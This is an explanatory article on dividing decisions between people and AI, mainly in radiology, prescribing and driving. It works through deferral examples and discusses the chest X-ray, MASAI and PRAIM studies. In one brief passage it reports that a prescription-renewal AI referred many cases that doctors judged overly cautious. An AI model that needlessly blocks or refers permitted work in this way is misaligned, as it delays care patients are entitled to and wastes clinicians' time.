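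Sometimes the person decides who does what, as when a driver chooses whether to switch on the automation. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) studies machines that people allow to make a decision without reviewing the result. The value of such a machine depends on which situations people hand over, so making it more accurate in situations where they always keep control adds no value.

### A worked example

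Suppose a machine is confident about 70% of cases. It errs on 2% of those and on 20% of the others. The person errs on 5% of the cases where the machine is confident and on 10% of the others. In 1,000 cases, the number of errors would be:

| Who decides | 700 confident cases | 300 other cases | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 14 | 60 | 74 (7.4%) |
| Person alone | 35 | 30 | 65 (6.5%) |
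| Machine takes the confident cases, person the others | 14 | 30 | 44 (4.4%) |

The divided system makes a third fewer errors than the person alone, even though the machine is less accurate than the person overall. Dividing the work helps because each is better on one group of cases. If the person were better on both groups, the best division would give the person every case.

The gain disappears quickly if the estimates are wrong:

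| What turns out differently | Errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44 |
| Machine errs on 5% of its confident cases | 65 |
| Machine errs on 8% of its confident cases | 86 |
| Machine's confidence has nothing to do with difficulty | 71 |
| Person errs on 15% of the cases passed on | 59 |
| Person errs on 17% of the cases passed on | 65 |
| Machine errs on 3% of its confident cases and person on 15% of the others | 66 |

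The person alone would make 65 errors, so the division stops reducing errors once the machine gets 5% of its confident cases wrong. A new scanner or a different group of patients could cause such a rise. Since no person looks at those cases, the hospital might not notice unless it checked a sample.

The last row is perhaps the most worrying because the two changes together make the divided system slightly worse than the person alone, though neither would cancel the gain by itself.

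It is less clear than the table may suggest that people do worse when they handle mostly hard cases. Each case takes more effort, but the person in this example reads 300 cases instead of 1,000 and so may be less tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50. Its method assumes that accuracy rises as the person warms up and then falls as they tire, and it counts each deferral towards their workload. It relies on simulated people, so it can't establish how fast real people's accuracy falls.

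In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou (2026) instead estimates the person's current reliability from their recent correct and incorrect decisions. The method deferred more effectively than earlier ones in tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. But it needs quick feedback, and a hospital may learn only months later that a radiologist missed a tumour.

Following whichever of the person and the machine is surer can give worse results than relying on either alone, even when each one's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a machine is 80% sure about each of 200 scans and gets 160 right. A person also gets 160 right, with 90% confidence and 90 correct answers on the first 100 scans, and 70% confidence and 70 correct answers on the second 100. Suppose also that the machine gets all of the first 100 right but only 60 of the second. Following the surer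 one means using the person's answers for the first 100 scans and the machine's for the second, which gets only 90 + 60 = 150 right.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that this is a general problem. Any fixed rule that uses only the stated confidences will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it practically always follows the same one. The exception is a party that is completely certain. The division in the worked example avoids the problem because it also uses the error rates of the person and the machine on each group of cases. A hospital therefore needs these error rates for its own patients and radiologists before it divides the work.

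### Three divisions of radiology work

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed separate roles for AI and radiologists in a 2025 editorial. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the editorial, describes three versions of the proposal.

In the AI-first model, software prepares the case, for example by gathering relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and software drafts the report and suggests follow-up. Both models divide the work by step. The case allocation model instead assigns some scans to software alone, some to radiologists, and the rest to both together, so part of the work remains blended. A hospital may also switch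 between models. For example, a trauma centre could use the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when it teaches trainees.

Rajpurkar told Orenstein (2025), in *Getting Along With AI*, that case allocation was the most promising of the three. The argument for all of them is that radiologists who read a scan together with software are prone to automation bias and automation neglect. If only one party makes each judgement, nobody has to decide how far to trust the other.

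*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect problems when a person and an AI look at the same evidence. If the software flags a shadow that the radiologist has already seen, the radiologist may count the shadow twice. In the paper's model, when the two rely on largely the same information, the machine alone does best as soon as it is more accurate than the person. When their information overlaps less, the assisted person outperforms the machine alone until the machine is more accurate than the person by some margin.

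The case for separate roles is still an inference from the faults of blended control. Most of the evidence comes from studies of assisted reading, such as a large chest X-ray experiment, and Rajpurkar and Topol themselves ask for pilot programmes to test their models in hospitals.

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, draws a different conclusion from the same evidence. He told Orenstein that where AI alone beats AI with a doctor, doctors need to be trained to use AI well. Rajpurkar would presumably answer that radiologists don't know when to trust the software, and that training would have to teach them this. The two disagree less than it seems, because Langlotz accepts that software might work best without any oversight on screening scans that are almost certainly normal. He still wants a person to judge its output in detection and triage.

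Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners objects that patients don't want AI systems to care for them autonomously. Better accuracy doesn't answer that objection, though a hospital could ask patients for consent. *Beyond autonomy* also argues that AI should be a teammate rather than a doctor. Yet it warns that experts defer to the software even when their own first judgement was right, which is Rajpurkar and Topol's main reason for having experts and AI work separately.

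Kottler also explains why a division that suits one department may not suit another. Suppose software detects 95% of ill patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. In a screening programme where 1% of 10,000 people are ill, it clears 8,915 people, of whom 5 (about 1 in 1,800) are ill. In an emergency department where 30% of 10,000 patients are ill, it clears 6,450, of whom 150 (1 in 43) are ill. Clearing scans without a radiologist is much easier to defend in the first setting. But the 1 in 1,800 figure partly reflects how rare the disease is, since the software misses 5% of ill patients in both settings.

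Rajpurkar concedes that the evidence of bias comes from tools that look for only one kind of finding. More general systems, which check a whole scan for many conditions, might work so differently with radiologists that the argument no longer holds. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in such systems because he co-founded a2z Radiology AI, which develops them. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* reports that both men expect the boundaries between the three models to "often blur" in practice.

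### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and the system selects a treatment from a list doctors approved in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system offers only creams and other topical treatments and does not cover severe acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that clinicians take over when a patient needs another kind of drug or doesn't improve.

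The division between AI and doctors changes in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes from the company's own account:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Blended |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Partitioned, with later review of every case |
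| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Partitioned, mostly without review |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives a stricter schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

These targets are weaker than they sound. Even if none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Agreement with doctors is also weak evidence that the acne will clear up, and doctors who see the AI's choice first may agree too readily. In the third stage, if 10 of 1,000 prescriptions were wrong and caused no complaint, a random 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time. The low risk of acne creams makes these weaknesses easier to accept than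 they would be for stronger drugs.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, shows what the first stage can reveal. Before the launch, company data showed that the AI matched doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest they asked for more information, though a second doctor usually thought this unnecessary. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to doctors, who judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

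In 1,000 requests, that would be about 65 renewals that the first doctor questioned and 87 needless referrals. Doctronic can reduce the referrals by loosening its rule, but this will probably add doubtful renewals. The sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors did the review. Still, the drop from 99% to 91% is a reason to be cautious about Nolla's pre-pilot figure of 96% agreement.

Both pilots have met resistance. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had begun, and in April 2026 asked the state to suspend it. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules for Nolla but not federal ones, which may treat the software as a medical device. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to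 disclaim responsibility for harm caused by the AI's output.

### Costs at the boundary

Each handover takes time. In the worked example, the person makes 30 fewer errors than the machine would on the 300 cases passed on. If each case takes the person five minutes, that is 25 hours of work, or 50 minutes for every error avoided. This may be worthwhile in cancer screening but not in sorting customer emails. Where the machine can't wait, as in a moving car, it can pass on only the cases that leave a person enough time to take over.

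The person who receives a case may also lack its context. The 1951 report warned that an air traffic controller can't decide well in an emergency without "an adequate understanding of the traffic picture", including the moments just before the emergency. A doctor who takes over a patient from a chatbot has a similar problem if the chatbot doesn't pass on the earlier answers. Passing on the chatbot's notes saves time, but if they include its provisional diagnosis, the doctor's decision is no longer independent of the chatbot's. A designer can have the chatbot pass on the facts without the diagnosis, though its choice of facts may still influence the doctor.

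The boundary also has to be clear to both sides. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interaction*, which draws on interviews with air traffic controllers and trials of a simulated decision tool, calls a clear division of responsibilities vital. A rule that keeps adjusting to the person's tiredness may lower the error rate but make it harder for them to know which cases are theirs.

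De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that Fitts's list omits tasks that neither people nor machines do well. The deferral rule has the same gap, because it always picks the better of two options even if both are bad. If the machine would err on 45% of certain scans and the radiologist on 40%, the rule sends those scans to the radiologist, even though the patient needs another test or a second specialist. A designer has to add that third option separately.

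Other cases belong partly to each side. A chest scan may show an obvious fracture, which the software reports with confidence, and a faint nodule that it can't judge. If the rule assigns whole scans, this one may go to the software because of the fracture, and the radiologist who would have noticed the nodule won't see it. Assigning each finding separately avoids this, but the radiologist then has to open the scan, so the division saves much less time.

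## Do doctors diagnose better with AI advice or with the cases divided?

Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal to give AI and radiologists separate roles draws on an experiment that Rajpurkar helped run. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average.

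### The chest X-ray experiment

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Radiologists read them under four conditions:

- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray and the AI's predictions
- the X-ray and the patient's clinical history
- the X-ray, the predictions and the history

The patient's history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray, so a radiologist with the history had information the AI lacked. For example, a cloudy patch in the lung could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely.

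For each possible finding, radiologists used a slider to estimate the probability that it was present and chose whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so Agarwal and colleagues had each one work under several conditions. One group of 159 read a different set of 15 cases under each condition. Another 33, all from a Vietnamese healthcare system, read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then read them again with it.

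Most of these findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to read every case with the history. They counted a finding as present if the radiologists' five probabilities averaged above 50%. Accuracy here means agreement with that panel. The panel can be wrong, but the results were similar under other standards, including one that used only the cases where the panel clearly leaned one way.

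When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, and they took 4% longer per case. But their average distance from the panel's verdict did not change significantly, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced that distance by 4%.

The AI's predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others, which left the average roughly flat. Radiologists who saw a prediction made smaller errors when the AI gave a probability close to zero and larger errors when it gave a middling one. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Overall, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI.

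The AI alone scored 0.85 on the AUC, a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking of patients. A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' unaided probabilities with the AI's scored 0.88. So the radiologists had useful information of their own but did not combine it well with the AI's.

### Two errors in combining evidence

The errors are easier to see in odds. A probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3 to 1. Someone who gets a new piece of evidence should multiply their odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the finding is present than if it is absent. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so Agarwal and colleagues describe a radiologist's use of a prediction like this:

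log(odds with AI) = b · log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d · log(odds without AI)

Someone who combines the evidence correctly gives the AI's evidence and their own a weight of 1 each (b = d = 1), using a likelihood ratio that accounts for what they have already seen on the X-ray. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own.

Giving the AI's evidence so little weight is called automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of a finding at 3 to 1, and the AI has different evidence that also favors the finding by 3 to 1. The combined odds should be 9 to 1, or 90%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at about 3.5 to 1, or 78%.

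The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Suppose the odds start even, and the same misleading shadow leads both a radiologist and the AI to odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying the two gives 9 to 1, but the single shadow supports only 3 to 1. Agarwal and colleagues call this error *signal dependence neglect*.

In the shadow example, automation neglect happens to help, because it keeps the radiologist at 3.5 to 1, close to the right answer. Double counting does more harm when it moves the radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, and for one patient the radiologist's estimate is 50% and the AI's is 30%. Because 30% is above the usual 10%, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as fresh evidence raises their own, to about 59% with the estimated weights. But the AI may have reached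 30% because of the same shadow that led the radiologist to 50%, in which case its lower figure is a reason for the radiologist to lower their estimate.

The radiologists in the experiment behaved much like this. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their average probability estimate, whereas correct updating would have lowered it.

Automation neglect alone could not explain the harm. A radiologist who only gives the AI too little weight moves in the right direction and stops too early, so whenever the advice changes their decision, it changes it for the better. Signal dependence neglect can explain it. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by what ignoring the overlap would do to them, then looked at how the AI had actually changed the average error:

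| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the radiologist the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 percentage points |
| Moves the radiologist the right way, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +3.2 percentage points |
| Moves the radiologist the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 percentage points |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost nothing, which matches the flat average.

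This explanation is less certain than the finding that the AI's advice did not help on average. Agarwal and colleagues did not register the comparison of models in advance, and they had to estimate how much each radiologist's evidence overlapped with the AI's. They also did not determine whether radiologists reason badly or misunderstand how the AI works.

### Why dividing the X-rays does better

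Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each case to work out who should decide it: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They put a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, with or without the AI, and estimated from the participants' choices that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding.

Giving radiologists the AI's advice was rarely the best option. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its advice made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was even more accurate and took none of their time. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without its prediction.

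For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This division would lead to fewer costly errors than having radiologists read every case, and would save about $4.90 per patient.

This comparison is partly direct. All three options use the same AI and the same patients, so differences in software or case difficulty can't explain the result. But nobody worked under the divided arrangement. Agarwal and colleagues calculated its results from radiologists' readings of an ordinary mix of patients. Dekker and Woods's objection applies, because radiologists who receive only the cases the AI can't settle may read them differently. The calculation also handles one finding at a time, while an X-ray can show several.

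Training radiologists to combine the evidence correctly could change the answer, because many more patients would then be better off with a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Even then, if a missed finding cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would just make the same decision.

The training would have to correct both errors, though. If it only persuaded radiologists to trust the AI as much as themselves, both weights would become 1. In the shadow example, their odds would rise to the full 9 to 1, from 3.5 to 1, and in the example with the AI's 30%, their estimate would rise from 59% to 79%. Radiologists would also have to learn to ask what the AI could have noticed that they had not.

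A short briefing is probably not enough. Before they began, the participants read about the AI's performance and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions. In a 2026 replication cited by Agarwal and colleagues, Daniel Martin found that radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more from the AI. Feedback on their unaided readings might therefore help, but the experiment did not test this.

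A formula could also combine the doctor's and the AI's judgments, as one combines human and AI commands in a shared-control robot arm. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a system that looks for a missing corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. It takes a weighted average of the AI's probability and the doctor's confidence, giving the AI a weight of 0.7 for junior doctors and 0.5 for senior ones. Senior doctors were right in 96.8% of cases alone and 98.1% when combined with the AI, a small difference on a limited set of images.

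Averaging suits estimates based on overlapping evidence. If a doctor and an AI both estimate 75%, the average is 75%, which is right if both estimates come from the same shadow but too low if they come from different signs. Combining estimates by formula also gives doctors a reason to exaggerate, since a doctor who expects the AI to disagree can report 95% instead of 80% to pull the result back toward their own view. Agarwal and colleagues mention such strategic reporting but leave it for later research.

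### Lung clots

No patient's treatment depended on the chest X-ray experiment, and most participants had little time to get used to the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists who used AI in their ordinary work for up to five years. The study covers 117,063 scans of patients with a suspected clot in the lung arteries, which 389 radiologists read between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites of one large health system adopted the software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022.

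When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue. Ordering the queue was partitioned by step, because the software did it by itself. Diagnosis was blended, because the radiologist made the diagnosis but the software showed an orange alert and a heat map over the suspicious spot.

In practice, the arrangement was almost entirely blended. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was already open, so moving the scan up the queue made no difference. A hospital that buys such software to speed up urgent cases may in effect be getting a second opinion on scans its radiologists have already opened.

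Radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. At first they rejected nearly 30% of the positive results, but by the second year they rejected only about 12%. They may have overcome automation neglect as they saw how often the software was right, or they may just as easily have stopped checking its results carefully, which would be automation bias.

To tell these apart, we would need to know whether the radiologist or the software was right when they disagreed. Repeat scans provide only limited evidence. Some patients had a second scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the software did not detect. In 54% of these second scans, neither the radiologist nor the software found a clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have dissolved under treatment. Only 3.8% of all patients had a second scan within that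 time, and they were probably not typical.

Some radiologists rejected half of the software's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. Those who inspected about a quarter of the alerts, by moving the cursor over them, agreed with 91% of the positive results. Agreement was about 81% both among those who inspected 8% of alerts and among those who inspected 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who inspected the fewest alerts mostly relied on their own judgement, while those who inspected the most looked closely enough to find reasons to reject an alert. An agreement rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how carefully someone uses advice.

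The share of scans with a clot diagnosis hardly changed, at 10.1% before the software and 10.3% after. Death rates also stayed about the same. After the rollout, the average radiologist read 10.4 of these scans per month, up from 5.3, and the time from order to diagnosis rose only from 3.6 to 3.7 hours.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues see a possible productivity gain here, but they have not yet estimated the software's effect. The monthly number of scans had been growing for years before the software arrived, and the group of radiologists changed too. The study doesn't include a partitioned arrangement for comparison, and it doesn't show whether diagnoses became more accurate.

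### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Breast screening provides stronger evidence on outcomes, because a large Swedish trial, MASAI, assigned women at random. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

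The software's score determines whether one or two radiologists read the image, so that choice is partitioned. The diagnosis is blended, because the radiologists judge the image with the software's help. No woman received a result from the software alone.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Sending nearly nine in ten mammograms to one reader instead of two would reduce the workload by about that much.

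Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Among the 105,934 women in the trial, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. This met the trial's target of showing that AI raised the rate by no more than 20%, but it doesn't show that AI lowered the rate.

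Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

For most women, then, one radiologist with AI did at least as well as two without it. We can't tell from the trial whether this came from the sorting or from the marks on the images, because the same group had both. A third group with the sorting but no marks would have separated the two effects. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer or *overdiagnosis*, which means finding cancers that would never have caused trouble.

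The German study, PRAIM, used software in a different way. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the examinations of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose whether to use the AI. For those who did, the software handled examinations in three ways:

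- It tagged 59% as normal in the radiologist's worklist.
- It rated 1.5% as highly suspicious. If the radiologist judged one of these normal, an alert showed the suspicious area and asked for a second look.
- It gave no prediction for the remaining 39%.

The tags and alerts are blended control, since radiologists still read every image and made the decision. When the software gave no prediction, radiologists worked without advice, which is close to partition by case. This fits the chest X-ray experiment, where uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate. The German radiologists saw no uncertain predictions, but they did see when a tag was missing, so these readings were not wholly independent of the software.

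After statistical adjustment, radiologists with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and those without it found 5.7. Both groups recalled about the same number of women for further tests. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Doctors will need to follow the women over the coming years to learn whether the radiologists were right to reject the other alerts.

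The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked some useful functions. Without the adjustment, recalls were clearly higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method in several ways and the results held, but a randomised trial would have avoided this selection problem. The team included people from Vara, which makes the software.

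More than half of the extra cancers were early and non-invasive, and some of these might never have become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was smaller, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, and could have been due to chance.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared the examinations it tagged as normal, with no radiologist reading them. This turns the blended arrangement into a partition by case, with the same software and the same women:

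| Arrangement | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists without AI | 5.7 | 38.3 |
| Radiologists read everything, with AI | 6.7 | 37.4 |
| AI clears "normal" examinations, radiologists read the rest | 6.7 | 32.6 |

The partition would have removed 57% of the reading and avoided many needless recalls, but it would also have missed 20 cancers. Radiologists using AI found these cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, about one in 7,700, and recalled 1,905 women to do so.

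These are calculated results, like those for the divided chest X-rays. They assume that radiologists would read the remaining examinations just as they did in the study. Those examinations would contain about 16 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6 overall. Radiologists who see cancer more than twice as often might stay more alert, or they might recall more women.

A hospital can also have a radiologist and an AI read the same mammogram without seeing each other's result. This is still blended control because both readings affect the decision. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial of this kind, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists did not see the AI's results. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist and the AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2% fewer. Either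 difference could be close to zero. The trial shows that blended control doesn't require giving the doctor AI advice to weigh.

### Better than doctors alone, or better than the AI too?

The Swedish and German studies compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't. That is the right comparison for a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge of every case. But we also need to know how well the AI does alone to choose between giving doctors AI advice and dividing the cases between doctors and AI.

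Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis pooled the results of 106 experiments, mostly with AI that makes predictions rather than writing text. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when people working alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that combinations tended to lose in decision tasks and gain when people created content, and that the overall loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

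Given the chest X-ray experiment, we would expect a loss when the AI is stronger, because a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight will overrule many of its correct answers. As with deferral, dividing the cases can still beat a stronger AI alone if someone can identify the cases where the person does better.

For generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026, but only about 9% of their measured effects come from experiments that tested the AI alone. Those 54 experiments varied widely, and leaving out the eight most unusual ones shrinks the combination's deficit from 0.35 standard deviations to 0.20. The analysis covers far more than medicine, so it gives only a rough idea of what to expect in a clinic.

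*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a meta-analysis of 23 studies, found that clinicians caught 66% of cancers without AI and 79% with it. They correctly cleared 82% of patients without cancer when working without AI and 87% when working with it. The overall improvement was not statistically significant. These comparisons, too, are only between clinicians with and without AI, so they don't show how dividing the cases would affect accuracy.

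### Language models as diagnostic advisers

Doctors can now discuss a whole case with a language model, which may suggest diagnoses they had not considered. The first well-known randomised trial was discouraging. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sánchez reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

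A later trial with a purpose-built system had better results. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested 70 clinicians in two workflows, which differed in whether the clinician or the AI judged first. Clinicians scored 85% in one and 82% in the other, compared with 75% for those using their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The better design closed much of the gap between the clinicians and the AI, but the clinicians still did not do better than the AI alone.

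The gap may arise because doctors give the model only part of the case. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined this with chat logs from two randomised trials. Some physicians pasted in the entire case, while others summarised it or asked short questions as if using a search engine. No approach led to higher scores than the others. How doctors use the answer may matter more than what they type, which would fit the automation neglect in the chest X-ray experiment. This can't be confirmed from the chat logs, which don't record how much weight a doctor gave each answer.

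How the AI presents its answer may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment on radiology cases in which physicians' accuracy rose by 5 percentage points with a standard answer from the model and by 2.5 with a list of possible diagnoses, though neither gain was statistically significant. Across the generative-AI experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people gained more when the AI explained its output, but the experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

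Advice may help most where doctors lack specialised knowledge. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease, then tried again with a language model's suggestions. Their scores rose, and the differences between less experienced doctors and specialists were no longer significant. Every physician saw the suggestions before trying again, so part of the gain may have come from thinking about the case a second time.

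Written cases also favour the AI because someone has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and chosen which facts to write down. The doctor and the model read the same text, so the doctor has almost no information that the model lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy and the AI never used it. A doctor at the bedside may notice that a patient is short of breath or has misunderstood a question. The high scores of language models on written cases are therefore weak evidence for letting them diagnose alone in a clinic. They are better evidence for a division by step, in which a doctor gathers the facts and the model proposes the diagnosis, but these trials did not test that division with real patients.

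## Which design helps people notice and correct the machine's mistakes?

A driver whose car steers the wrong way may have only a second or two to notice and correct it, while a radiologist who doubts an AI's prediction can look at the X-ray again. Researchers have argued about the two designs more directly in driving than in medicine, and several driving experiments have tested both with the same machine. Most of this work compares a guided steering wheel with a car that steers itself under the driver's supervision.

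### How supervising drivers lose track

*Situation awareness* means noticing what matters in the surroundings, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. For example, a driver may notice that a parked car has its front wheels turned, realise that it could pull out, and get ready to brake. A driver supervising automation can skip all this for miles without consequence, because the car stays in its lane anyway. If the automation then fails, the driver has to work out what is going on before responding.

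Drivers can also lose track of which automated systems are on. A car may have separate systems for speed, lane keeping and emergency braking, and some of them switch on or off without the driver's command. A driver who thinks the automated steering is still on after it has switched off will let the car drift.

Supervision also makes the workload uneven. People have little to do for long periods and then a great deal within seconds, and they fill the idle time with other things. In *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) gave drivers in a simulator a visual search task on a side screen. The drivers finished an average of 6.6 searches while steering by hand and 35.2 while the car drove itself. Free time doesn't always harm attention, though. De Winter and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers knew more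 about their surroundings with automation than without it, probably because they had a reason to keep watching and no longer had to steer.

*Over-reliance* means trusting automation more than its reliability justifies, and a good record for the automation encourages this. De Winter and colleagues describe a simulator study by Radlmayr and colleagues (2018) in which drivers whose automation had always worked braked later in an emergency than drivers whose automation had worked only half the time.

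Better automation can make the remaining failures harder to catch. Suppose one system fails every 100 km, and drivers catch 99% of its failures because they have learned to expect them. A better system fails only every 10,000 km, but its drivers have stopped watching closely and catch only half. The first system has one uncaught failure per 10,000 km and the second has one per 20,000 km, so making the system a hundred times more reliable only halves the rate of uncaught failures. Wickens and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack hypothesis, because taller trees fall harder.

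### The dispute between Abbink and De Winter

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated the two designs in front of their students for ten years before publishing their arguments in 2022. Abbink defends haptic shared control of the steering wheel, and De Winter defends traded control.

Abbink blames the problems of supervision on partition rather than on automation itself. Under blended control, a driver who feels the motor pull towards the wrong line can resist without switching anything off, and learns over time where the machine tends to go wrong. Abbink argues that traded control works in aircraft because pilots, unlike drivers, are selected and trained by airlines, fly in pairs and usually have more time to react.

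Abbink also doubts that cars will soon manage without drivers. When the COVID-19 pandemic kept test drivers at home in 2020, the main developers of driverless cars had to suspend operations. But Abbink accepts that traded control will be the best design once the automation is reliable enough for carmakers to take responsibility while it is active.

De Winter replies that keeping the driver in the loop leaves the steering open to the driver's errors. Guidance also has only small benefits in ordinary driving. On a narrow simulated road, drivers strayed an average of 8.7 cm from the centre of the lane when they steered alone and 7.4 cm with guidance. Automation can follow a lane more accurately than a person, so De Winter sees no reason to involve the driver in its steering.

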